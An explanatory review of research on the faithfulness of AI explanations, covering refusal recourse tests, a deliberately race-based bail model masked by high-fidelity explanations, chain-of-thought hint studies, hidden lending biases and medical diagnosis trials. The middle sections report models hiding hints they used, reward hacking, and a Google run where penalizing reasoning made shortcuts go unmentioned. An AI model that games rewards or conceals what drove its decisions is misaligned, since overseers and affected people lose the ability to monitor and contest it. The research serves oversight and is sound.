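Arunkumar V tests an explanation by asking whether changing the facts it cites, but not the request, could reverse the decision. A reason here is a set of facts that together are enough for refusal, but would not be if any one were removed. An explanation passes only if it cites at least one changeable fact from every reason. The housing explanation fails because it cites nothing from the second reason.

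If all the reasons for a refusal share a fact, stating any one of them in full is enough. This was true in one of the study's seven rule systems, which controls access to code, because the reasons for refusal all involved the user's role. The other six systems covered food assistance, student aid, housing and access to computer systems. In these, no single correct reason was enough in at least 95% of the refusals with several reasons.

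### How often the advice would fail

Twenty language models explained 210 denials that had more than one reason, five times each. By default, the researcher asked for two to four sentences for an audit log. Depending on the model, 74% to 97% of the explanations disclosed a rule that had applied, and 23% to 99% passed the recourse test.

Gemma-3-12B had the lowest score. It disclosed a rule that applied in 88% of its explanations, but only 23% passed the test. The five frontier models, proprietary systems from Anthropic and OpenAI, passed in 92% to 99% of cases, so the problem in the housing example is mostly one of smaller models. It has not disappeared from the stronger ones, though, as the results by number of reasons show:

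| Reasons for the denial | Small open models | Open models with reasoning switched on | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 76% | 84% |

Applicants with four or more reasons had to change 4.5 facts on average, so a notice that followed the US guidance on four reasons could easily leave one out.

These percentages are also optimistic, because an explanation passes if any change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision, even if it never mentions that change. Arunkumar V therefore had 13 models write to the applicant and then made exactly the changes they proposed. The advice worked in only 8% to 56% of cases, depending on the model, while 37% to 95% of the same explanations passed the looser test.

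Another language model extracted the facts and the proposed changes from each explanation. The author labeled 200 explanations by hand, and the model and the author agreed on whether an explanation passed 95% of the time. Nobody checked the extraction of proposed changes in the same way, so the figures on advice are less certain.

### Which rule a model names

A separate test measured which reason a model gives when several apply. It used an invented gateway that blocks some actions by AI agents. The gateway checks eight rules in order, and the first one that matches blocks the action. There were two to four reasons to block each of the 100 blocked requests.

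When Claude Haiku 4.5 gave only one valid rule, it was the first one listed in 96% of cases, compared with 39% expected by chance. That explanation was faithful because the first matching rule was the one that had blocked the request. Five smaller models gave the first rule in 36% to 55% of such explanations. The rule they gave most often was against sending data to unknown domains, although it was never the first to match.

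When told instead that the order of the rules had no meaning, three of the smaller models still named that rule disproportionately often after it had moved to the middle of the list. Arunkumar V concludes that models favor salient reasons. Sending data to an unknown domain sounds like something a security system would block, so a reader would probably find the explanation convincing. The rule did apply, but a different rule had determined the decision.

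The order of the rules also affected how useful the explanations were. Reversing the list never changed whether the gateway blocked a request, but it raised the share of explanations that passed the recourse test from 32% to 65% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 71% to 87% for Haiku. An organization could therefore make its explanations better or worse by reordering its rules. The order probably matters because some of the gateway's rules depend on the same facts, so fixing one problem sometimes fixes another, and the order influences which problem the model mentions.

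### Asking whether the advice would work

Checking that an explanation is correct doesn't catch this failure. When a denial had only one reason, disclosing a rule that applied reliably predicted that a small model's explanation would pass the recourse test, but when there were several reasons, it predicted this no better than chance across all 20 models.

Language models that graded the explanations had the same weakness. When asked whether the reasons were true, three of them rated 84% to 89% of explanations 4 or 5 out of 5, and these ratings were a poor guide to which explanations would help. Arunkumar V also asked them whether the request would succeed if the person changed exactly the facts in the explanation. With this question, GPT-6 Luna separated good explanations from bad ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.97 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Qwen3.8-27B scored only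 0.67, so the result also depends on how capable the grader is.

The simplest remedy was to ask for every rule that caused the denial. This raised Gemma-3-12B's pass rate from 23% to 84%, and every other open model with much room to improve also did better. Asking what the person would need to change made almost no difference in the three small models that received this instruction. It is more dependable for the organization to compute the full list of reasons from its own rules and give it to the model. With this list, the same three models passed 95% of the time on average.

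Complete explanations have drawbacks. The small models cited 4.6 facts on average when asked for every rule, up from 3.3, and more of those facts were irrelevant. Someone trying to get around a security system could also use a full list of reasons to work out what to change. For benefits and housing, Arunkumar V argues that the applicant's interest should prevail, and that applicants should be told every reason or at least warned that there are others. That seems right, since a warning takes one sentence and could spare the family a pointless second application.

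Sometimes an applicant can't do anything to reverse a denial. She can't change her age, and a lifetime ban on public housing stays in place whatever she does about her savings. In the three benefit systems, such facts ruled out recourse in 45% to 86% of the denials with several reasons. These percentages are based on all the combinations of facts the rules allow, so they don't show how common such cases are among real applicants. It would be most useful to tell these people plainly that reapplying is futile, but the study didn't measure whether models do so.

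## Explanations that leave out the deciding factor

Arunkumar V knew every rule behind each refusal, so he could tell when a model had named the wrong one. Most AI systems don't come with a list of the rules behind their decisions, so an outsider can observe only their inputs and outputs. An explanation can match nearly all of these and still leave out the deciding factor.

### A bail model that used race

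After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home or must wait in jail until the trial. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) built a program to help with such decisions, using court records on about 32,000 defendants. They first asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant the program should use and which it should ignore. The students most wanted it to ignore race and gender, and to use earlier jail terms and failures to appear in court.

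The researchers then deliberately built a program that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the jail terms and missed court dates. One of its rules classed Black men who did not pay rent as risky. The program correctly classified 83% of the defendants in a test set.

A second program wrote the explanations. Without examining the bail program's rules, it searched for a short list of if-then rules that matched the bail program's outputs as often as possible. Lakkaraju and Bastani call the share of matching outputs the explanation's fidelity. When they forbade the second program to use race and gender and rewarded it for using jail terms and missed court dates, its rules still matched 98.2% of the outputs.

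This is possible because facts about people are correlated. Suppose everyone in one neighborhood is Black and everyone elsewhere is white. A rule about the neighborhood gives the same output as a rule about race for every defendant, so its fidelity is perfect. It is still unfaithful, because the program never used the neighborhood. More cases of the same kind wouldn't reveal this. Someone would have to test a case that breaks the pattern, such as a Black defendant from a white neighborhood.

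Forty-one of the students then saw either the bail program's own rules or one of three explanations, and said whether they would trust the program enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Outputs matched | Would deploy the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program's own rules | Named | Not named | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation | Named | Named | 98.9% | 10% |
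| Explanation | Not named | Not named | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation | Not named | Named | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so one or two people could account for the gap between 70% and 88%. The gap between the explanations that named race and gender and those that didn't is much too large for that, and the students' comments confirm that they were mainly looking for these two factors. The researchers had warned all the students that the explanations showed correlations rather than causes.

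The participants were students rather than judges, and only 16 of the original 47 claimed in-depth knowledge of bail decisions. But the last explanation would have given a judge no more information than it gave them. Being able to ask questions seems to have helped. Six other students could request further explanations, for example of how the program treated defendants of different races, and only one of them would have trusted it. Six is a very small sample, though one would expect people to trust the program less once they could see the hidden factor.

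### Two tests of faithfulness

The bail program's rules fit on half a page, but nobody can write out a language model's rules. Researchers therefore test the model's explanations by changing the input and observing how this affects the output.

One test looks for factors that the explanation leaves out:

1. Give the model a question and record its answer.
2. Add a cue to the question, such as an extra word or a hint.
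3. Keep the cases in which the answer changed because of the cue.
4. Check whether the new explanation mentions the cue.

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that gave a correct answer with a false explanation. The model was given a description of a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and had to judge the statement "A tall person in a suit". It answered that the description neither supported nor contradicted the statement, because not all men are tall. When the researchers inserted the word "blue" before "suit", the model correctly answered that the statement contradicted the description. Its explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which didn't mention the color, even though adding the color had changed the answer.

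Atanasova and colleagues found such an insertion in 37% to 59% of cases for the worst-scoring model on each of three sets of questions. These models were small, and the researchers warn against reading the figures as an overall rate of unfaithfulness, since they had searched for words that would produce such failures. An inserted word may also change the answer indirectly, by shifting the model's attention to another part of the text.

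The other test looks for factors that the explanation includes but the model did not use. The researcher changes whatever the explanation calls decisive and sees whether the output moves. *Vision* (2026) gives this a formula:

Δ = average of |f(x) − f(x′)|

An explanation is unfaithful if a large change in the factor it cites, with the rest of the case kept the same, produces only a small change in the output.

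Suppose a bank's program scores applicants from 0 to 100, approves anyone with at least 60, and explains three refusals by high debt (the figures are invented):

| Applicant | Original score | Score with half the debt | Score with a different postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 41 | 43 | 66 |
| B | 52 | 51 | 74 |
| C | 38 | 41 | 63 |

Halving the debt moves the scores by an average of (2 + 1 + 3) ÷ 3 = 2 points, and all three applicants still fail. Changing the postcode moves them by an average of (25 + 22 + 25) ÷ 3 = 24 points, and all three pass, so the deciding factor was postcode, not the debt given in the explanation.

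Changing one factor does not always show whether it mattered. The family with too many assets and a home of its own would still have been ineligible without the assets, although the assets were a real reason for the refusal. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) therefore proposes removing the cited factor to see whether the model's confidence drops, then supplying only that factor to see whether the prediction returns. Atanasova and colleagues ran something like the second test. One of their models had explained an answer with "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." When they gave it only those two statements, it answered that people who are talking *are* having a chat.

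When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, researchers can also alter that reasoning. *RFEval* (2026) inserts reasoning that points to another answer and checks whether anything the model writes afterward changes. If nothing changes, the reasoning probably did not produce the answer.

An explanation can fail any of these tests. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this a condition of any useful check, and cites a 2018 finding that some explanation methods gave the same output after researchers randomized the model's weights. Those explanations could not have been about the model, however sensible they looked.

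### Hints that go unmentioned

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) credits Turpin and colleagues (2023) with extending the test of added cues to written reasoning. They used cues such as attributing an answer to an authority or arranging the answers in a pattern. These cues shifted models' answers on difficult reasoning tasks, but the models' written reasoning did not mention the cues.

Reasoning models, which developers have since trained to write at length before answering, also often leave out the deciding factor. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of these models with six kinds of hint. Young reports that when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. The rate was below 2% when a model had learned in training to exploit the hints for reward.

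Young repeated the test on 12 open models, which anyone can download, with 498 multiple-choice questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to that answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of them, or 69.7%. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not reliably better. It also depended on the hint:

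| Content of the hint | Acknowledged in the reasoning |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Tags in the question contain an answer key | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorized access | 79.4% |

The models acknowledged hints that involved breaking a rule most often, and hints based on social pressure least often. Young describes a similar result from a test of DeepSeek-R1 on logic puzzles, where the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model that reliably acknowledges one kind of hint may therefore not acknowledge another.

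The exact percentages are less certain. Young's hints were more explicit than Chen's, which probably helped raise DeepSeek-R1's rate from 39% to 74.8%. The percentages also depend on what counts as an acknowledgment. For the professor's hint, a method that first searched for key phrases found acknowledgments in 97.3% of cases, while a language model that was asked whether the reasoning had *depended* on the hint found them in 53.9%. Reasoning can evidently mention the professor and then present the choice as the model's own conclusion. On social-pressure hints like this one, two of the methods Young compared agreed barely more often than chance (kappa 0.06).

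Users often read only the final answer, which mentions the hint less often than the reasoning does. In a rough keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning and 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. The shorter length of answers may account for some of this gap, but people who read only the answer still usually see no sign of the hint.

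A model may settle on an answer before it finishes writing out its reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes research that found this in some models by measuring their internal activity.

### The same debt, weighed twice

Real questions rarely contain planted hints, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning in response to naturally worded prompts too. Reasoning models did better than other models but were still sometimes unfaithful.

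*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looked for unmentioned factors in decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. One language model read sample applications and suggested facts that might influence the outcome. The researchers then generated pairs of applications that differed only in one of these facts and gave both to the model under test. They reported a factor if it shifted decisions significantly in one direction and the model cited it in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision flipped.

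One pair of loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other, and both explanations cited the same debt-to-income ratio without mentioning religion. In the rejection, it described the ratio as too serious a concern to overcome. In the approval, it said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the ratio. Each explanation is a reasonable account of a trade-off, so a reader would have to see both to notice that the model had weighed the same factors differently.

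Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. In both hiring and loans, five of the seven models had an unmentioned preference for women, and the detected effects of race also favored minorities. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean a systematic shift and leave open whether each shift is unfair.

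Most of these effects are small, and for about a third of them the 95% confidence interval includes zero. The generated pairs may also have differed in more than the intended fact, although a filter removed 42% of the candidate factors, partly for this reason. To test the method, the researchers instructed a model to favor certain applicants without saying so, and the method detected 34 of the 40 planted preferences. The models are from 2025, and newer ones may not have the same preferences.

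### A penalty that changed the wording

On 13 October 2026, Google described what happened when it accidentally trained suspicious reasoning out of a model. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) present the episode as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning, even when it looks suspicious.

The training run was a small one, outside any released model. It included a penalty for reward hacking, which means earning a reward by a shortcut that the developers did not intend, such as code that passes a test without solving the problem. The penalty was supposed to apply to the model's work but also reached its written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

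| | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Shortcut-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was cheating far less, when it was probably cheating more. However, the 61% refers to vocabulary. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning mentioned fell from 88.8% to 63.6%, so most were still visible at the end. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

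Training a model on ratings of its explanations carries a similar risk. Raters see the explanation but not what caused the decision. If they give lower ratings to explanations that mention an unwelcome factor, as the law students did with race and gender, training favors explanations that leave it out. The model can get the higher rating either by no longer using the factor or by using it without mentioning it, and the rating would be the same in both cases.

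Google's run penalized shortcuts rather than using ratings, so this is an argument by analogy, but other experiments support it. In *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, researchers penalized models when their final output mentioned a form of cheating. The mention also disappeared from the reasoning, which they had not penalized. A team at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, saw reasoning diverge from behavior under a penalty that was unrelated to cheating and only kept the model close to its earlier version. The team compared two runs and calls the work preliminary.

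Keeping ratings out of training is not quite enough, because choosing among a system's outputs can have the same effect. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* warns that when a system generates thousands of candidate solutions and picks the "best" one, it may pick polished but incorrect reasoning.

It is safer to score explanations by how well they predict what the model does when the facts change. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* suggests giving credit in proportion to the number of correct predictions, using a check that the explanations could not have been trained to pass. A developer would therefore have to keep some tests out of training, since a model trained on all of them could learn to pass them.

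### Can readers tell?

Models' unfaithful explanations would matter less if readers could recognize them. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine being news reporters choosing a headline with an AI assistant's help. The headlines came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with different kinds of explanation. For some of these explanations, the researchers had told the model to give a false account of its reasoning.

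When participants rated responses one at a time, their trust in the assistant did not differ detectably between the kinds of response (p = 0.60), and it averaged close to 4 out of 5 even for false explanations. When they compared several responses side by side, they ranked the false explanations lower. Kanaan's raters also found comparing easier than scoring, but chatbot users normally see one explanation at a time.

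Even the rankings may overstate how well readers can detect misleading explanations. A model instructed to lie may write clumsily, and participants could have ranked its explanations lower for that reason. Sharma and colleagues also had no proof that the other explanations were faithful and relied on the model's own account.

The results with images are similar. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), people estimated ages from photographs with the help of a model, and highlighting was supposed to show which parts of each photograph the model had used. They rated good highlighting 5.37 out of 7 for how reasonable and understandable it was, and random highlighting 4.71. Most called the explanations reasonable even when the highlighting obviously did not focus on a face, and faulty explanations did not significantly lower trust in the predictions.

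Omissions are especially hard to notice. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether people could find errors that researchers had planted in a model's reasoning. Participants caught contradictions and invented facts fairly often, but noticed missing content only 40% of the time. A confident tone made them less likely to find errors but did not lower their trust. In this study, the missing content left a gap in the argument. When an explanation leaves out what caused the answer, the omission should be even harder to find, because the argument can be complete without it.

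The text of an explanation may contain few clues that the deciding factor is missing. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026), seven open models either solved a math problem step by step or were given the correct answer and told to justify it. For five of the seven, surface features of the text distinguished real solutions from justifications barely better than chance. Measurements of the models' internal activity did better, but ordinary readers don't have access to those.

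Two older studies are more encouraging. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), people reported equal trust in an accurate classifier whether its explanations were truthful or random, but they followed its recommendations more often when the explanations were truthful. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) found that laypeople's trust tended to rise when explanations were more faithful, while experts' trust rose when explanations agreed more with what they already knew. If this holds generally, the professionals who check AI decisions may be the easiest to mislead. The law students fit this pattern, since they believed that race and gender should play no part in bail decisions and mostly trusted the program when its explanation left out both factors.

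### When a justification is enough

An explanation can justify an answer without reporting what caused it, and that may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether the answer is right. If a model guesses a theorem and then writes a valid proof, a mathematician who checks every step knows that the theorem is true, even though it began as a guess.

This works when the reader can check the reasons and they are enough to support the answer. The nephew who has promised his uncle a laptop can decide for himself whether a promise should outweigh $100, whatever made the chatbot say so. It doesn't work for Claude's two loan decisions, because Claude used the same ratio of debt to income to justify both approval and rejection. The applicants could have confirmed the ratio, but that would not have told them which decision was right. A reader who suspects that the reasons would support either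 answer can ask the model to argue for the opposite one and see whether it uses the same facts.

Unfaithful reasoning can also be a warning sign. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that reasoning can help people monitor a model if it tends to reveal dangerous behavior, even if it doesn't mirror the model's internal computation. Even after Google's accident, the reasoning revealed nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts.

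But a justification isn't enough when people need to know what caused the decision. A credit company that must explain what it "actually applied" can't do so by giving reasons it might have applied. Anyone who has to predict the next decision also needs to know the actual cause. A judge who reads that a defendant missed two court dates can check the record and may find it reason enough to keep him in jail. She still wouldn't know that the program had ignored those dates, or that it might have cleared a white defendant with the same record.

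## Explained diagnoses: skin lesions and radiology

Medical diagnosis lets researchers study how explanations affect both people who can check them and people who can't. A patient who reads that her mole has an irregular border, for example, may not know how irregular a border has to be to cause concern. Diagnoses can also be compared with a correct answer, such as a biopsy result, so researchers can tell when people were right to rely on the AI.

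*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports one experiment with 623 lay people and another with 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the work on 4 August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*. The detailed figures here come from the December 2025 preprint. The main result for lay people seems not to have changed, since the lead author repeats it in round numbers in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026), an article from his department, Columbia DBMI.

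### Four displays and two orders

The lay participants looked at photographs of skin and decided whether each showed a melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole. Beforehand they read a short guide to warning signs such as asymmetry, an irregular border and several colors. Each person judged 12 images with help from an AI that classified ten of them correctly. This accuracy of 83.3% was close to the AI's accuracy in the researchers' own tests.

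Participants saw the AI's advice in one of four displays:

- The prediction and the AI's confidence in it.
- A heat map of the areas that had contributed to the prediction, made with Grad-CAM.
- Three similar images that carried the same diagnosis.
- A few lines of text giving reasons for the diagnosis.

An image classifier made the diagnosis. The researchers then gave it to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can process images, and asked the model to explain it from the image. They presented wrong diagnoses in the same way as right ones. GPT-4V's text is therefore only a justification of the kind Jacovi and Goldberg warned about, and a lay reader has to judge it without much knowledge of skin conditions.

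The instructions also told GPT-4V to list only criteria it was certain of and to say nothing else. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the text sound more confident.

The experiment also varied when people saw the advice. In half of the conditions, people judged each image without advice, then saw the advice and could change their answer. In the other half, they saw the advice from the start, then reconsidered their answer with the advice hidden.

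### What the text did for lay people

With the AI's help, lay people's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. Nearly all of the improvement was on harmless moles, where their accuracy rose by 11 percentage points. Their accuracy on melanomas rose by half a point, which could easily be due to chance, so the AI mostly reduced false alarms.

The effect depended heavily on whether the AI was right. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points:

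| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Text had the largest effect, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Its advantage over the bare prediction when the AI was right (p = 0.18) and its disadvantage when the AI was wrong (p = 0.11) could each be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that text widened the gap between the effects of right and wrong advice. The gap was 34.5 points with text and 23.2 points without it, a difference of 11.3 points (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 21.6). These changes can be measured only in people who first judged alone, so each row is based on roughly 80 participants, each of whom saw only two wrong predictions.

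The losses are larger than the gains partly because people began with more right answers than mistakes. If they began at about 70% accuracy on both kinds of image, right advice could add at most 30 percentage points, while wrong advice could remove up to 70. On that assumption, text corrected about 45% of the mistakes it could have corrected and spoiled about 30% of the right answers, compared with 29% and 21% for the bare prediction. Like the invented loan officer, lay people accepted more good advice and more bad advice, but they also became more accurate overall.

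Whether text helps on average depends on how often the AI is right. If p is the AI's accuracy, then:

Average effect = (p × gain when right) − ((1 − p) × loss when wrong)

For text at the study's accuracy of 83.3%, this gives (0.833 × 13.4) − (0.167 × 21.1), or about 7.7 points. For an AI that is right 60% of the time, it gives (0.6 × 13.4) − (0.4 × 21.1), or −0.4 points.

| AI's accuracy | Average effect of the bare prediction | Average effect with text |
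|---|---|---|
| 95% | +7.4 | +11.7 |
| 83.3% | +4.7 | +7.7 |
| 60% | −0.7 | −0.4 |

Advice with text stops helping when the AI's accuracy falls to about 61%, and the bare prediction stops helping at about 63%. Below 57.5%, text does worse than the bare prediction, but by then people would be better off without either. (All this assumes that people would respond to each piece of advice as they did in the experiment. Someone who used a 60% accurate AI for long would probably start to doubt it.)

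Judged by average accuracy alone, text explanations look like the better choice for any AI worth using, so the case against them has to rest on how harmful the errors are. In 1,000 judgments with an AI that is 83.3% accurate, text would produce about 40 more right answers than the bare prediction where the AI was right, and about 11 more wrong answers where it was wrong. Text is still better unless the 11 added mistakes are, on average, almost four times as harmful as the 40 it prevents. They could be if the AI's errors were mostly missed melanomas and its correct predictions were mostly of harmless moles.

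### Poor explanations that worked anyway

Three dermatologists scored every heat map, text explanation and set of similar images from 1 to 5 for correctness (how accurate it was given the image) and informativeness (how much it could support a diagnosis). Their agreement was modest, with a kappa of 0.42 for correctness and 0.37 for informativeness. The researchers averaged the three scores and called an explanation low-quality if its average fell below 3 on either scale. This label therefore covers both false explanations and true but useless ones, and other dermatologists might have sorted many borderline cases differently.

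When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, lay people gained 11 to 12 points more from text than from a heat map, and about 9 points more than from similar images. (The preprint's main text gives p-values of 0.002 and 0.011 for these differences, but its supplementary table gives 0.020 and 0.041.) When the explanations were good, there was no detectable difference. Text seems to remain persuasive even when it is poor, unlike heat maps.

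Zewe goes further in the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (2026), reporting that lay people found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. The preprint's figures for text fit this claim, as the gain was nearly 10 points larger with low-scored than with high-scored text, but the preprint reports no test of that difference.

The poor text did no harm in these cases because the diagnosis was right. But people who don't notice poor reasons may also accept them for a wrong diagnosis. High scores didn't protect against this, since high-scored text lowered accuracy 12 points more than high-scored heat maps did when the AI was wrong (p = 0.033).

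Text can describe an image fairly accurately and still support the wrong conclusion. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V rarely invented visual signs, but often cited criteria that were only partly or unclearly present. In one case, the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the text gave the mole's mismatched halves as a reason. A reader who had just learned that asymmetry is a warning sign would see some asymmetry and agree. Checking a reason against the image doesn't help much if the reader doesn't know how much asymmetry a harmless mole may have.

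### Primary care physicians

The physicians had a harder task. They looked at 12 images and entered up to three possible diagnoses for each, with the most likely first. Most images showed one of four conditions: eczema, a rash called pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease or a rare skin lymphoma. The AI was right in about 79% of cases.

On their own, the physicians put the correct diagnosis first 11.5% of the time. With the AI's help, this rose by about 21 percentage points. The gain was 25.8 points with the prediction alone, 21.6 with heat maps, 21.0 with similar images and 17.7 with text, the reverse of the lay people's ranking. Zewe reports that clinicians did best with no explanation, but the difference between the prediction alone and text could be due to chance, and only about 19 physicians per display made a diagnosis without the AI first.

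Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy with any of the displays, but their accuracy had little room to fall. Physicians who are right 11.5% of the time can lose at most 11.5 percentage points, even if they believe everything the AI tells them. Accuracy also doesn't change when a physician replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one. The results therefore support a weaker claim than those made by Xu and colleagues, who take them as evidence of resilience, and by Columbia DBMI's article, which describes expertise as a firewall.

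A comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task avoids part of this problem. The researchers called participants deferential if they were right only on images where the AI was also right. After adjusting for other differences, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). It was also 7.3 percentage points lower among participants who knew more about skin disease.

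This measure has its own weakness, because a person can count as deferential without ever having followed the AI, by finding its two or three wrong cases too difficult. More knowledgeable people will solve more of those cases unaided, so they are less likely to count as deferential. The same weakness affects another finding, that deferential lay people had been less accurate to begin with (65.8% against 72.5%). The research team concludes that the people who need help most are the easiest to mislead. That is plausible, but this definition of deference would produce some of the pattern by itself.

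The physicians may also have relied on the AI too little. With its help, they put the correct diagnosis first in about a third of cases, although the AI was right in more than three quarters. They included the correct diagnosis among their three in about 60% of cases, up from 16% without it. Many seem to have added the AI's suggestion to their list but kept their own first choice. This could be sensible in a clinic if the physician also tests for the second and third possibilities.

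Text explanations had one clear benefit for physicians. Those who were more confident also tended to be more accurate when they had text explanations (a correlation of 0.49), whereas confidence and accuracy were almost unrelated without AI (0.08). But when the AI was wrong, text explanations made lay people's confidence a worse guide to whether they were right.

### Judging before seeing the advice

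Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's, so that its answer can't anchor their own. In Columbia DBMI's article, Xu says that people, including physicians, deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation first, and that the effect was particularly strong with text.

The preprint's evidence for this is thin. Order made no detectable difference to final accuracy for lay people (p = 0.65) or physicians (p = 0.57). Among lay people, the share of deferential participants was 7 to 10 points higher in each of the four displays when the advice came first. None of these differences is statistically significant alone, but their shared direction is suggestive. Among physicians who saw text, the share was 19 points higher before adjustment and 12 points higher after it, which could still be due to chance (p = 0.15). Order made no difference to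 physicians who saw the bare prediction.

Other studies have also found that early advice can anchor people. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathologists' judgments shifted toward an AI's predictions, and that time pressure made the shift larger. This matters for the recommendation because hurried clinicians are also the most likely to skip writing down their own answers.

But holding the advice back can also make it less useful. The radiology team cites research on older diagnostic software which found that suggestions improved physicians' accuracy when they came before the physician had formed a hypothesis, but did little afterward. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized trial by S. S. Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, both as a first opinion and as a second one.

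On this evidence, judging a case before seeing the AI's answer is a reasonable precaution, but it hasn't been proven to help. It makes most sense for clinicians who are good at the task, because their independent answers are more worth protecting than those of a physician who is right one time in nine.

Zewe describes a variant that might avoid some of the drawbacks. The user gives a first hypothesis, and the AI then suggests other conditions to consider instead of giving a diagnosis. Physicians already seemed to use the AI this way, to add to their list of possible diagnoses.

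### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, reached a much more favorable conclusion about text. The study recruited 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real patients' cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. Each case had a description of about 55 words and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed their diagnoses in their own words.

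One group worked without AI. The other three received advice from GPT-4 in different formats:

- **Short answer:** one diagnosis, with a brief rationale at most.
- **List:** five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a short comment.
- **Step-by-step reasoning:** one diagnosis, with an account of the findings that led to it.

The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in. One patient had been blind in one eye for years, and scans showed a mass behind it and tumors in her liver and spine. The step-by-step version correctly concluded that a melanoma of the eye had spread, but the list put metastatic carcinoma, a different kind of cancer, first.

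Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning had the highest accuracy. It was 12.2 percentage points higher than without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2), 7.2 points higher than with the short answer (0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points higher than with the list (3.2 to 16.3). The paper's abstract gives these differences as percentages, but they are percentage points. Neither the short answer nor the list was detectably better than no AI. The radiologists still found the three formats about equally helpful.

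Spitzer and colleagues attribute the gain to the radiologists' ability to follow the reasoning and spot its errors. Their own figures on how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the AI only partly support this. The ranges reflect whether GPT-4's explanation was itself correct:

| Format | Cases GPT-4 got right | Radiologists agreed when GPT-4 was right | Radiologists agreed when GPT-4 was wrong |
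|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 15 of 20 | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List (first item) | 13 of 20 | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 16 of 20 | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists showed far less overreliance when they saw step-by-step reasoning than when they saw the list, but no less than when they saw the short answer. They accepted about 30% of wrong diagnoses with either the reasoning or the short answer. Step-by-step reasoning did better than the short answer because GPT-4 gave the right diagnosis more often and radiologists accepted right diagnoses more often. They accepted right diagnoses at least as often when the reasoning contained a mistake (94%) as when it didn't (91%), which suggests they weren't checking the steps closely. Perhaps they recognized the diagnosis as right and didn't need the steps.

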